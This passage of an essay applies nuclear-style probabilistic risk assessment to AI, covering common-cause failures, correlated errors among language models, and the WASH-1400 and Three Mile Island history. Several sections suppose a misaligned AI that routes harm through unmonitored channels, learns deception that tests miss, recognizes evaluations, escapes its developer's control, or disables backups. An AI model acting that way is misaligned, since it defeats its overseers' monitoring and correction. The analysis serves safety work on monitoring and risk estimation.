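Some PRA practitioners disagreed with the committee. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, accept that attackers adapt but point out that every probability is conditional on something. An analyst can estimate the chance of each attack given the present defences, and update the estimate when they change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and the way engineers condition their estimates. They also argue that intelligence agencies already make such judgments but lose information by expressing them in words instead of numbers. In 1951,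 US analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Their argument about conditioning is logically sound. If the analyst asked again after the guards had moved north, and the specialists answered that every attacker would now go south, the event tree would give the correct 3%. But the specialists would have to answer again for every arrangement of guards the owner was considering, and ten entrances, each guarded or unguarded, allow 1,024 arrangements. With a model of what the attacker wants, the analyst can work out the attacker's choice for all of them.

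In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) raise the harder problem that attackers can learn things the defender doesn't know. In their example, attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect against one attack, reducing its deaths to 100,000, or against both, reducing the deaths to 200,000 for either one. A conventional analysis recommends defending against B because it looks like the attacker's better choice. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, and the attacker would then try A. Defending only against B leaves an expected loss of 180,000 lives, compared with 144,000 for defending against both.

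The defender's analysis can change the risk. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who has seen the defender rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, however carefully the specialists made the ranking.

In a further reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) insist that a defender can't produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge the defender lacks. Their earlier article recommends instead considering all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows, and choosing the defence whose worst result across them is least bad.

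The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) among the usable methods and says that the Department of Homeland Security has applied it to nuclear terrorism. It also says that many of these scenarios are so complex that PRA may be difficult to apply, and that the main challenges are identifying the scenarios and estimating their probabilities and consequences.

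Game theory replaces one set of guesses with another, about what the adversaries know, want and have. In one example from the report, researchers modelled the Philippine government's campaign against an armed group on Mindanao, with each side choosing its moves over three years, and compared the results with what had happened. Nobody could check a model of nuclear war that way. As the National Academies observe elsewhere, analysts often approach nuclear war through an adversary's decisions, but approach nuclear terrorism mostly through the availability of nuclear materials, which governments can count and lock up.

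### Where to draw the line around AI

A reactor site has a physical boundary, its fence. For AI, the smallest useful boundary is probably around one model and its tools, instructions and safeguards. An analyst can describe such a system about as specifically as a reactor, at least until someone changes it. But this boundary leaves out what would happen if someone stole a copy of the model and ran it without the safeguards.

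An analysis of the whole company would include its security, its other models and its internal use of them, but it would omit a rival that builds something similar a few months later. Lifland criticized Carlsmith by arguing that humanity survives only if no developer's system goes wrong. Only an analysis of the whole world can cover that condition, and it also has to cover governments, markets and wars.

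The choice of boundary can greatly change a risk estimate even when everyone agrees on the facts. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, places AI on the kind of chart that refineries use to rank dangers. The engineer takes the chance of human extinction from a 2023 survey of AI experts, in which the median was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. He or she acknowledges that this is a total for the whole field, while industrial risks are usually annual figures for one operation. Spread evenly over ten projects and 50 years, 5% comes to one in 10,000 per project per year. According to the engineer, a well-run refinery routinely accepts about that much annual risk from a single source, but the risk is of one death, not extinction.

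Refinery analysts also consider only "credible" scenarios, which include an exploding reactor vessel but not a meteor strike on the plant. The engineer counts human extinction from AI as credible because many people acknowledge that it could happen, and sets aside the arguments about how intelligent minds behave, although the case for that risk largely depends on them. Experience and chemistry help refinery analysts decide what is credible, whereas the decision to include extinction from AI draws on much the same opinions as the probability the analyst later assigns to it.

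AI analysts also lack an equivalent of the heat balance, which sorts every possible core melt into two categories and has no exceptions because it rests on conservation of energy. Carlsmith's premises come closest, but he lists exceptions to them himself.

The end state is also harder to define for AI than for a reactor, where analysts can check whether a simulated fuel temperature passes 2,200 °F. Carlsmith's fifth premise ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. If AI systems ran most companies and ministries, and people had the legal right to take back control but never used it, observers with the same information could disagree about whether those people were disempowered. Nor could observers confirm at any date that the condition was permanent, because people might still recover control later.

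Nuclear analysts avoided a similar difficulty by ending Level 1 at core damage, which comes before any harm to the public and is easier to define. An AI analyst could, for example, estimate how often a model runs for more than a day on computers outside its developer's control, since two analysts could agree on whether that had happened. Someone would still have to estimate how often such an escape leads to catastrophe, and analysts would then disagree about disempowerment again.

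### Pumps, attackers and AI systems

A capable AI system that pursued its own aims would be more like the attacker at the two entrances than like a pump. It could notice which of its actions the developer monitors and use the others, so an event tree that gave each safeguard a fixed probability of failure would be too optimistic.

Sceptics such as Thorstad dispute that such systems will have aims that conflict with their developers'. If the sceptics are right and a model's harmful actions are errors that serve no aim, the errors will not move to another channel when the developer starts watching the first one. A fixed probability for each safeguard would then be a reasonable approximation.

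The dispute affects what a developer should do. Suppose a model could cause harm through the code it writes or the messages it sends, and the developer can monitor the code closely or monitor both less closely. Suppose also that the figures for the two entrances apply, and that harmful acts are equally frequent whether or not the model is an opponent. If *p* is the probability that it is one, the annual risk with close monitoring of the code is

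1% × (1 − p) + 3% × p.

Dividing the effort gives 1.5% either way. The two policies are equally good when *p* is 25%. A developer who thinks *p* is lower should concentrate on the code, and one who thinks it is higher should watch both.

Some failures can become more likely to occur where the defences miss them, even if the model has no aims. The engineer in MIRI's essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. If developers train a model to pass the tests they use to catch it deceiving them, the training rewards honesty, but it also rewards deception that the tests miss. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through a comparable process, which also requires no aims. An analyst who measured a test's detection rate before such training could not assume the same rate afterwards.

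When people misuse a model, the problem of opponents arises whether or not the model has aims of its own, because the people misusing it do. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can keep rephrasing the request until a safeguard fails.

AI developers have one advantage over the Department of Homeland Security because they can put the suspected opponent, the model itself, through thousands of trials. The National Research Council's committee recommended exercises in which people play terrorists, because real terrorists were not available. The reliability of a developer's results depends on how well it can keep the model from recognizing the trials as trials.

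### Whether narrower questions can be bounded

Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, doubt that analysts can list the ways a frontier AI system might fail. PRA assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance. General-purpose systems keep acquiring abilities, and each new ability may bring failures nobody had considered. Rapid progress can also change the probabilities suddenly, and the harm depends on who uses a system and where. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the mistake in their output.

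Analysts have no agreed test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where they have detailed catalogues of attack techniques. For loss of control, they have no past cases to start from. The workshop's participants therefore suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound may help an analyst compare safeguards, but it can't establish that a system is safe enough, because the missing scenarios could account for most of the risk.

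Most existing models also describe a single attack against a fixed defence, but attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, and sometimes during an attack. Analysts could model these reactions, which would require many more uncertain inputs, or they could update their models often. Participants worried that the field doesn't have the resources to keep up.

Jackson and colleagues give nuclear analysts slightly too much credit when they draw a contrast with reactors, because nuclear analysts can't prove that their lists of possible accidents are complete either. Their advantage is that a reactor has one main job and a design that changes slowly, so there are decades in which a near miss can reveal an accident they overlooked. A new AI model may be obsolete before anyone discovers what was missing from its list.

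The workshop's objection is strongest against an analysis of everything AI might do. The National Academies' 2023 report makes a similar point about nuclear war and suggests that narrower questions may be easier to answer and more useful to decision makers. Its examples include whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended, and how likely a particular sensor at a border crossing is to detect a given level of radiation. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field will need several models, each suited to a different question, rather than one model of all AI risk.

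Take a coding agent that a company allows to change its billing software. The question is how often the agent will permanently destroy customer records. The permission settings show which databases it can reach, much as a plant drawing shows which pump feeds which pipe. Suppose the agent makes 50,000 changes a year and one in 100,000 would delete records by mistake, which is 0.5 initiating events a year. If a human reviewer misses one in ten of these and the backup fails once in 100 attempts, the frequency of permanent loss is

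0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year,

or once in 2,000 years. These numbers are invented, but the company could get real ones from its logs and from tests of its reviewers and backups. It could also tell whether the end state had occurred, by trying to restore the records.

This estimate would no longer apply as soon as the company gave the agent new permissions, and it doesn't cover the same agent at another company. Adding up thousands of such estimates would not produce the probability of a global catastrophe, because each would cover only what happens inside its own boundary. A catastrophe might come from something that crosses several boundaries, such as one agent passing harmful instructions to others.

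The National Academies also conclude that decision makers may get more use from relative risks than from absolute ones. As in the blackout example, a wrong figure for how often the trouble starts would change the total but not the ranking of the safeguards. In the example of the two entrances, however, the event tree ranked the defences wrongly because the attacker responded to the guards. Similarly, an agent that wanted to destroy the records could disable the backup first, which would make the backup's good test results irrelevant.

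## How failures depend on one another

Multiplying the three failure probabilities of 0.05 in the blackout example is right only if losing one generator doesn't make losing the others more likely. The generators at a real plant are often the same model, burn the same fuel and are serviced by the same mechanics. Nuclear analysts draw some of these connections in their fault trees and account for others with a number estimated from past failures.

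### Links between failures in a reactor

| Link | Example | Usual treatment in a PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Shared support system | One cooling loop serves two pumps | Explicit: the loop appears under both pumps in the fault tree |
| Physical effect | A fire or flood reaches several machines | Mostly explicit, in a separate analysis of fires, floods or earthquakes; a fitted parameter covers lesser stresses such as dirt and vibration |
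| Shared design or maintenance error | A mechanic fits the wrong part to every generator | A fitted parameter |
| Operator action | A crew misreads the accident and turns off two systems | Explicit: each mistake is a basic event, and an earlier mistake raises the probability of a later one |

Shared support systems are the easiest source of dependence to model because plant drawings show them. Dependence between operator mistakes is harder to model. The NRC's SPAR-H method divides it into several levels, each with its own formula. At the "high" level, a mistake that would have probability P by itself has probability (1 + P)/2 after an earlier mistake, so a probability of 0.001 rises to 0.5005. The analyst chooses the level based on factors such as whether the same crew is acting and how much time has passed since the first mistake.

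Plant drawings don't show errors such as a mechanic misunderstanding a manual. For these, analysts use the NRC's database of common-cause failures, described in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022). The database includes events in which a single shared cause makes two or more components in one system fail or deteriorate at about the same time. It excludes events that began in equipment outside those components. For example, it leaves out a broken cooling loop that stops two pumps, which the fault trees already include.

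### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. The NRC says the flame ignited a temporary polyurethane seal. Workers fought the fire where it had started, but a draft was drawing it through the wall. According to an NRC bulletin from that year, nobody realized the fire had spread to the other side until it had badly damaged the control cables of two reactors.

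In the Browns Ferry fire, thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). The plant had two redundant sets of safety equipment so that one could fail without the other. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that nobody had expected a fire to affect both. Some control panel lights also gave false readings.

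The operators saved Unit 1 with an improvised method, lowering the pressure in the reactor and supplying water with a condensate booster pump. Even this failed for a time when the relief valves closed, which cut off cooling from the booster pump until someone repaired them, according to an event tree the NRC later published.

Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, David Lochbaum (2016) says in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire exposed a weakness in defence in depth, the practice of protecting a plant with several barriers in case some fail. The weakness is that one cause can defeat many barriers at once. Engineers already knew this in principle. In February 1974, a year before the fire, US regulators had published guidance on keeping redundant circuits independent.

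A fault tree drawn only from diagrams of pipes and pumps would have missed the connection, which depended on where the cables ran. So would a parameter fitted for identical pumps, because the fire disabled many different kinds of equipment. To cover a fire like this, analysts must trace the cables room by room and treat a fire in each room as an initiating event that may disable everything there.

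### The beta factor

The simplest fitted parameter is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes shared by the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and notes that it is still the default in industrial safety standards. If each of three generators fails with probability *p*, the shared part is βp and the rest is independent. The chance of losing all three is then approximately

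βp + [(1 − β)p]<sup>3</sup>.

Suppose that β is 5%. With *p* = 0.05, this gives

0.0025 + 0.0475<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0026,

or about 21 times the 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> for independent generators. The core damage frequency from blackouts rises from 3.8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to 7.8 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year, or about once in 130,000 reactor-years. Independent failures now account for only 4% of the total.

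The shared part also limits what the plant can gain from buying more generators.

| Number of generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if β is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 |

A fourth generator would make total failure 20 times rarer if the generators were independent, but only 4% rarer with a β of 5%. The owner would do better to replace one of the three with one of a different design, which might not share the same faults.

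Even a very small β can matter. In the example, the shared part is larger than the independent part once β exceeds about *p*<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25%. If the generators failed a fifth as often, with a *p* of 0.01, the threshold would be 0.01%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the safety systems of the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about any pair of barriers that seldom fail independently.

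### Estimating the shared fraction

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives generic beta factors of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, so 5% is an ordinary textbook value. American diesel generators have a much better recent record. Ma and Kvarfordt count about 153 independent failures to start and only one common-cause event from 2006 to 2020.

They use a more detailed model than the beta factor, which assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. Their alpha factors also allow for a cause that disables two generators out of three. If n<sub>k</sub> is the number of failure events in which exactly *k* components fail, then

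α<sub>k</sub> = n<sub>k</sub> / (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + n<sub>3</sub>).

The NRC estimates that when generators in a group of three fail to start, 0.27% of the failure events disable all three. The 90% range runs from 0.007% to 0.88%, a factor of about 130. If the shared fraction in the example is 0.27% instead of 5%, the chance of losing every generator is roughly double what it would be if failures were independent. At the bottom of the range it is 3% higher than under independence, and at the top it is about four and a half times as high. These figures are rough because the exact conversion depends on whether the plant tests its generators together or in turn, which can change the shared fraction by a factor of three. The example also applies the fraction to maintenance outages, which the NRC's estimates leave out because nothing has broken.

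The single common-cause event strongly affects the estimate. The database classifies it as the loss of both generators in a pair, so for a plant with three, the analysts had to judge whether the third would have failed too. They counted the event as half a double failure and half a triple failure. Calculating back from the published parameters gives an estimate of about 0.1% without the half counted as a triple failure.

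The estimate also depends on equipment other than generators, because Ma and Kvarfordt start from a prior based on all kinds of components. In that prior, a shared cause disables all three members of a group in about 0.5% of failure events, compared with 0.9% in the previous prior, which used older data. But the rate varies greatly between types of component. When extreme conditions clog the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, all three screens in a group fail together in about 6% of failure events. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate prior for each type of component, which lowers the estimates for generators and pumps by 10% to 70%.

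Future estimates will rest on even less data. The database gained about 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001, but only about three a year from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method to get meaningful estimates.

The shared fraction is therefore one of the weaker estimates in a nuclear PRA. But another analyst using the same database, prior and counting rules would also get 0.27%, and could check which event accounted for most of it.

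### Dependence between premises

Conditional probabilities can in principle account for every kind of dependence between premises, so a premise chain doesn't need a beta factor. But forecasters have to imagine how the premises depend on one another, and they can easily allow for too little dependence.

Suppose an argument has four premises. In half of all possible worlds, each premise has a 0.9 chance of being true, and in the other half, each has a 0.1 chance. Within either kind of world, the premises are independent. Each premise is 50% likely overall, so someone who treated them as independent would multiply 0.5 by itself four times and get about 6%. The true chance that all four hold is

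0.5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.33.

Conditional probabilities give the right answer only if the forecaster raises them steeply enough. If the first premise is true, there is a 90% chance that this is one of the favourable worlds, so the second premise is 82% likely. The third is then 89% likely and the fourth 90%. A forecaster who noticed the connection but raised these three figures only to 65%, 70% and 70% would get 16%, about half the true value. Raising the probabilities too little is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

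The two kinds of world might differ in how hard AI systems are to align. If alignment is very hard, developers are more likely to deploy misaligned systems, those systems are more likely to do serious damage, and a repair is less likely to work in time to prevent more. Fast growth in capabilities could connect a different set of premises by bringing powerful systems sooner and leaving researchers less time to make them safe and governments less time to respond.

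Dependence can also lower the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will cause great damage and a 50% chance that humans will lose control of it. If these premises are independent, the probability that both hold is 25%. But great damage might frighten governments into acting. If that reduced the chance of losing control after such damage to 20%, the probability that both hold would be 10%.

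One remedy, which Carlsmith favours, is to make the shared cause explicit. The forecaster estimates the premises separately for worlds where alignment is hard and worlds where it is easy, then weights the results by how likely each kind of world is. Critics can then dispute the weights directly. In the four-premise example, lowering the chance of the favourable worlds from 50% to 20% lowers the estimate from 33% to 13%. The weights and the probabilities within each world are still matters of judgment, and each further shared cause multiplies the number of worlds to consider.

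Nuclear analysts can't list every shared cause either, so they fit a parameter to past failures. A forecaster can't do the same for Carlsmith's premises because nobody has a record of many AI transitions showing how often the premises came true together.

### Shared errors among AI models

Researchers can measure how often different AI systems make the same mistakes, which is one kind of dependence. This matters because AI developers, like nuclear engineers, rely on defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several independent safeguards would all fail with a probability of one in ten billion. Five safeguards that each fail once in 100 cases would reach that figure. But if 5% of each one's failures came from a cause common to all five, they would all fail about once in 2,000 cases.

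AI models have many possible common causes of failure. Developers train them on overlapping text and often build several from the same base model. Software engineers met a similar problem long before language models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports the same pattern in AI-written programs, with the strongest overlap between programs from the same model.

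Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. The NRC warns its analysts that components from different manufacturers don't necessarily have different designs, and the same caution seems to apply to models from different AI developers.

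The amount of overlap depends heavily on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.12, while the average among most of the other models was 0.90. An analyst therefore can't measure the shared fraction for two models on one set of tasks and assume it applies to others.

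### Panels and joint failure

A developer who wants to know how much protection several models provide together can start from the average correlation between their errors. If *k* models have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

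All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some items were ambiguous, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. Kohli tried to account for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed on them, but this explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent voters.

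Correlations between pairs still don't determine how often all the members of a group fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so no pair is correlated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong 12.5% of the time. But if the number of wrong models is always odd, all three are wrong 25% of the time, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong. This is why nuclear analysts use separate alpha factors for double and triple failures.

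Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure in 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure of every model. Still, the result suggests that even an analyst who allowed for pairwise correlation could underestimate the risk of joint failure by half.

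The effect of dependence between failures varies with the gate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models were monitors and any one of them could raise an alarm, the system would miss a problem only when all 15 missed it, which is much rarer than a wrong vote. However, the developer would also get more false alarms.

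### Monitors that share a base model

A monitor has to catch the mistakes made by the system it watches. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a checking model can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the errors typical of the model it checks. A developer who tests the monitor on planted errors, or on another model's errors, may therefore overestimate how well it works. Models can show a related bias when they judge answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that all four model families they tested favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

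Some researchers have already applied the beta factor to AI, but mostly with assumed values. Ghanem and Al-Bander use it for AI auditors that share components with the system they audit. If γ is the chance that a shared component makes the system and all its auditors miss a fault, and *q* is the chance that each misses it otherwise, then *k* auditors and the system all miss it with a probability of about

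γ + (1 − γ)q<sup>k+1</sup>.

As with the generators, adding auditors can't reduce this below γ. The paper assumes, without measurements to support it, that an auditor from the same model family shares 90% of its misses, far above the 1% to 10% typical of redundant equipment.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied three models that vote on the safety warnings for a chemical. They varied the fraction of shared failures from 0 to 100%, but the highest estimate of the system's failure rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The effect was small largely because they defined that fraction relative to the best model's failures, and the best model seldom failed.

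Developers may be able to choose monitors that fail more independently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the outputs of 38 models in pairs, measuring how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. Pairs with less in common by this measure tended to share fewer errors on ten separate benchmarks. The relationship was modest, and even the most dissimilar pairs made the same mistakes more often than expected by chance.

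These measurements mostly concern wrong answers to questions with known solutions, so they can't tell a forecaster how closely Carlsmith's premises are connected. They are more useful for a narrow analysis, such as the one of the coding agent and the billing software, where a human reviewer missed one in ten harmful changes and the company permanently lost records about once in 2,000 years. Suppose the company replaces the reviewer with a monitor built on the same model as the agent. The monitor misses one in ten planted mistakes, so it looks just as good, but it misses six in ten of the agent's own. The frequency of permanent loss becomes

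0.5 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.003 per year,

or once in about 330 years. The company could measure the monitor's true miss rate by collecting the agent's own mistakes and counting how many the monitor catches.

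## How the estimates are checked against experience

In 1975, nuclear engineers had no core melts to check their estimates against, whereas a company can test a monitor by counting the mistakes it misses. About 200 reactor-years had passed without a core melt, which ruled out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year. The NRC's WASH-1400 estimated a rate of one in 20,000, about 300 times lower, so most of the reassurance came from the calculation rather than the operating record. The team gave a margin of error of a factor of five either way, or from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000.

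### The verdict on WASH-1400

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, thought that the NRC had presented these numbers with too much certainty. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history, Udall asked for a new summary in 1977 but got a technical review by seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. That review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that its margin of error was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

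The reviewers had found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team made the estimate too high by giving operators no credit for improvising, as the crew at Browns Ferry had done, and by often choosing cautious values for uncertain inputs. But the team also handled common-cause failures poorly and might have missed some accidents, which would make the estimate too low. The reviewers complained of "the invention and use of wrong statistical methods" and doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. They also found the calculations too hard to follow for outsiders to check properly.

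One reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience, which was one in 67 in 1975 and somewhat lower by 1978. If he was right, the method could help find a plant's weak points but add little to what the operating record already showed about the overall chance of a melt.

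The industry defended the estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that WASH-1400's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. Yet the company, which had worked on WASH-1400, also thought the error bars were 13 times too small. Both sides therefore agreed that Rasmussen's team had been overconfident, and disagreed only about whether anyone could tell if the estimate was too high or too low.

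On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped regarding the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff they could still use PRA to compare designs or rank accidents, but should not use WASH-1400's probabilities as the main basis for any decision. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that month, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

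### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on March 28, 1979, part of the core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed the steam generators had stopped, and the backup pumps supplied no water because of a maintenance error. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open while the control panel indicated it was closed. Water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

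Rasmussen's team had foreseen much of this. Before WASH-1400, safety engineers had worried most about large pipe breaks. The team found that small leaks mattered more, and a stuck valve causes a small leak. The team also expected the containment to hold back most of the radioactive material, which it did. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation still neglected small leaks and human error, even though WASH-1400 had identified both as important.

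The team had not foreseen that operators would turn off pumps they needed. According to Bartel, no sequence in the study's analysis of this reactor type includes that mistake. The team had also analysed only two reactors, and the pressurized water reactor it chose came from a different manufacturer and had different steam generators.

The accident was also the first real test of the estimate. US reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of a melt in that time was about 2% at the estimated rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, and about 10% at one per 4,000, the top of the team's range. One accident can't refute either rate, but it is about five times as likely under the higher one.

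### Learning from near misses

Because core melts are rare, Lewis and colleagues had recommended getting more information from operating experience by studying accidents that begin and then stop, which are more common. In an accident-precursor analysis, an analyst takes a real event, assigns a probability of one to every failure that occurred, and uses an event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining failures would have followed.

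Suppose the plant in the blackout example loses grid power and one of its three generators does not start. The initiating event and the first generator's failure have already happened, so their probabilities no longer count. The chance that the event would have damaged the core is the chance of losing the other two generators and then failing to restore power:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup>,

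or one in 4,000. If all three generators had started, the analyst would keep their ordinary failure probabilities and get one in 80,000. Adding up such figures for all the precursors in a group of plants, and dividing by the reactor-years in which they occurred, gives an estimate of the core damage frequency.

Real events require more judgment. On June 9, 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a near-twin of Three Mile Island, lost the pumps that fed its steam generators, and a relief valve stuck open. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of Wellock's history of nuclear risk, describes twelve equipment malfunctions in about twenty minutes. Two operators ran down to the basement rooms, undid padlocks and chains, and restarted the backup pumps by hand. An analyst has to estimate how likely the operators were to be too late. If one analyst says 1% and another says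 10%, their results for that branch differ by a factor of ten, and no record of similar attempts exists to show which estimate is closer.

In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) applied the method to US reactors from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 event reports, reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 1.7 × 10<sup>-3</sup> to 4.5 × 10<sup>-3</sup> per reactor-year (one in 590 to one in 220), which is 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's figure for a core melt.

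Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the total. Without it, the estimate would still be 17 to 45 times WASH-1400's. The Browns Ferry fire and an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California were also large contributors. Yet many of the individual inputs, such as how often particular safety systems failed, agreed with WASH-1400 to within a factor of ten. This agreement supports WASH-1400 less than it might seem, because errors in the same direction multiply along an accident sequence.

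The result caused a dispute even inside the NRC. Robert Bernero, who ran the division that had commissioned the work, warned colleagues in a 1982 memo, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Draft Report*, that the estimate was higher than those in typical PRAs and that some people questioned whether the analysts had used the right probabilities. According to a 1983 NRC memo, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations then assembled a team from its own staff, the utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute for the most extensive of several reviews.

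Adding actual accidents to the summed chances that near misses would become accidents counts the same risk twice. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a core melt. On average, one will. If the analyst counts that one as a full accident and adds 0.001 for each of the other 999, the total is about two, twice the expected number. The analyst can avoid this by using either the accident count or the summed chances alone. Correcting the double counting would lower the 1982 figure by perhaps half and leave it far above WASH-1400's.

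Other weaknesses could matter more. Minarick and Kukielka often used generic event trees that might not fit a particular plant, and plants did not all report events in the same way. William Cottrell, whose centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did the work, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100. The low end of the resulting range includes WASH-1400's figure of one in 20,000, and Cottrell thought the two results might not differ significantly.

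The sequel, also called *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covers 1980 and 1981. Most kinds of initiating event and system failure appeared to have become rarer, though not every decrease was statistically significant, and its analysts inferred that the risk had fallen. The NRC still publishes a summary every year. Smith reports that about 50 precursor analyses a year have helped to correct its plant models. In August 2020, for example, a windstorm cut grid power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The core was not damaged, but the NRC estimated the conditional probability of core damage at about 8 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or one in 1,250.

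### Counting core melts

Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, five large power reactors have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number would be one.

The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The table shows how much this matters.

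| How to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core worldwide | 5 | One in 4,000 | 0.4% |
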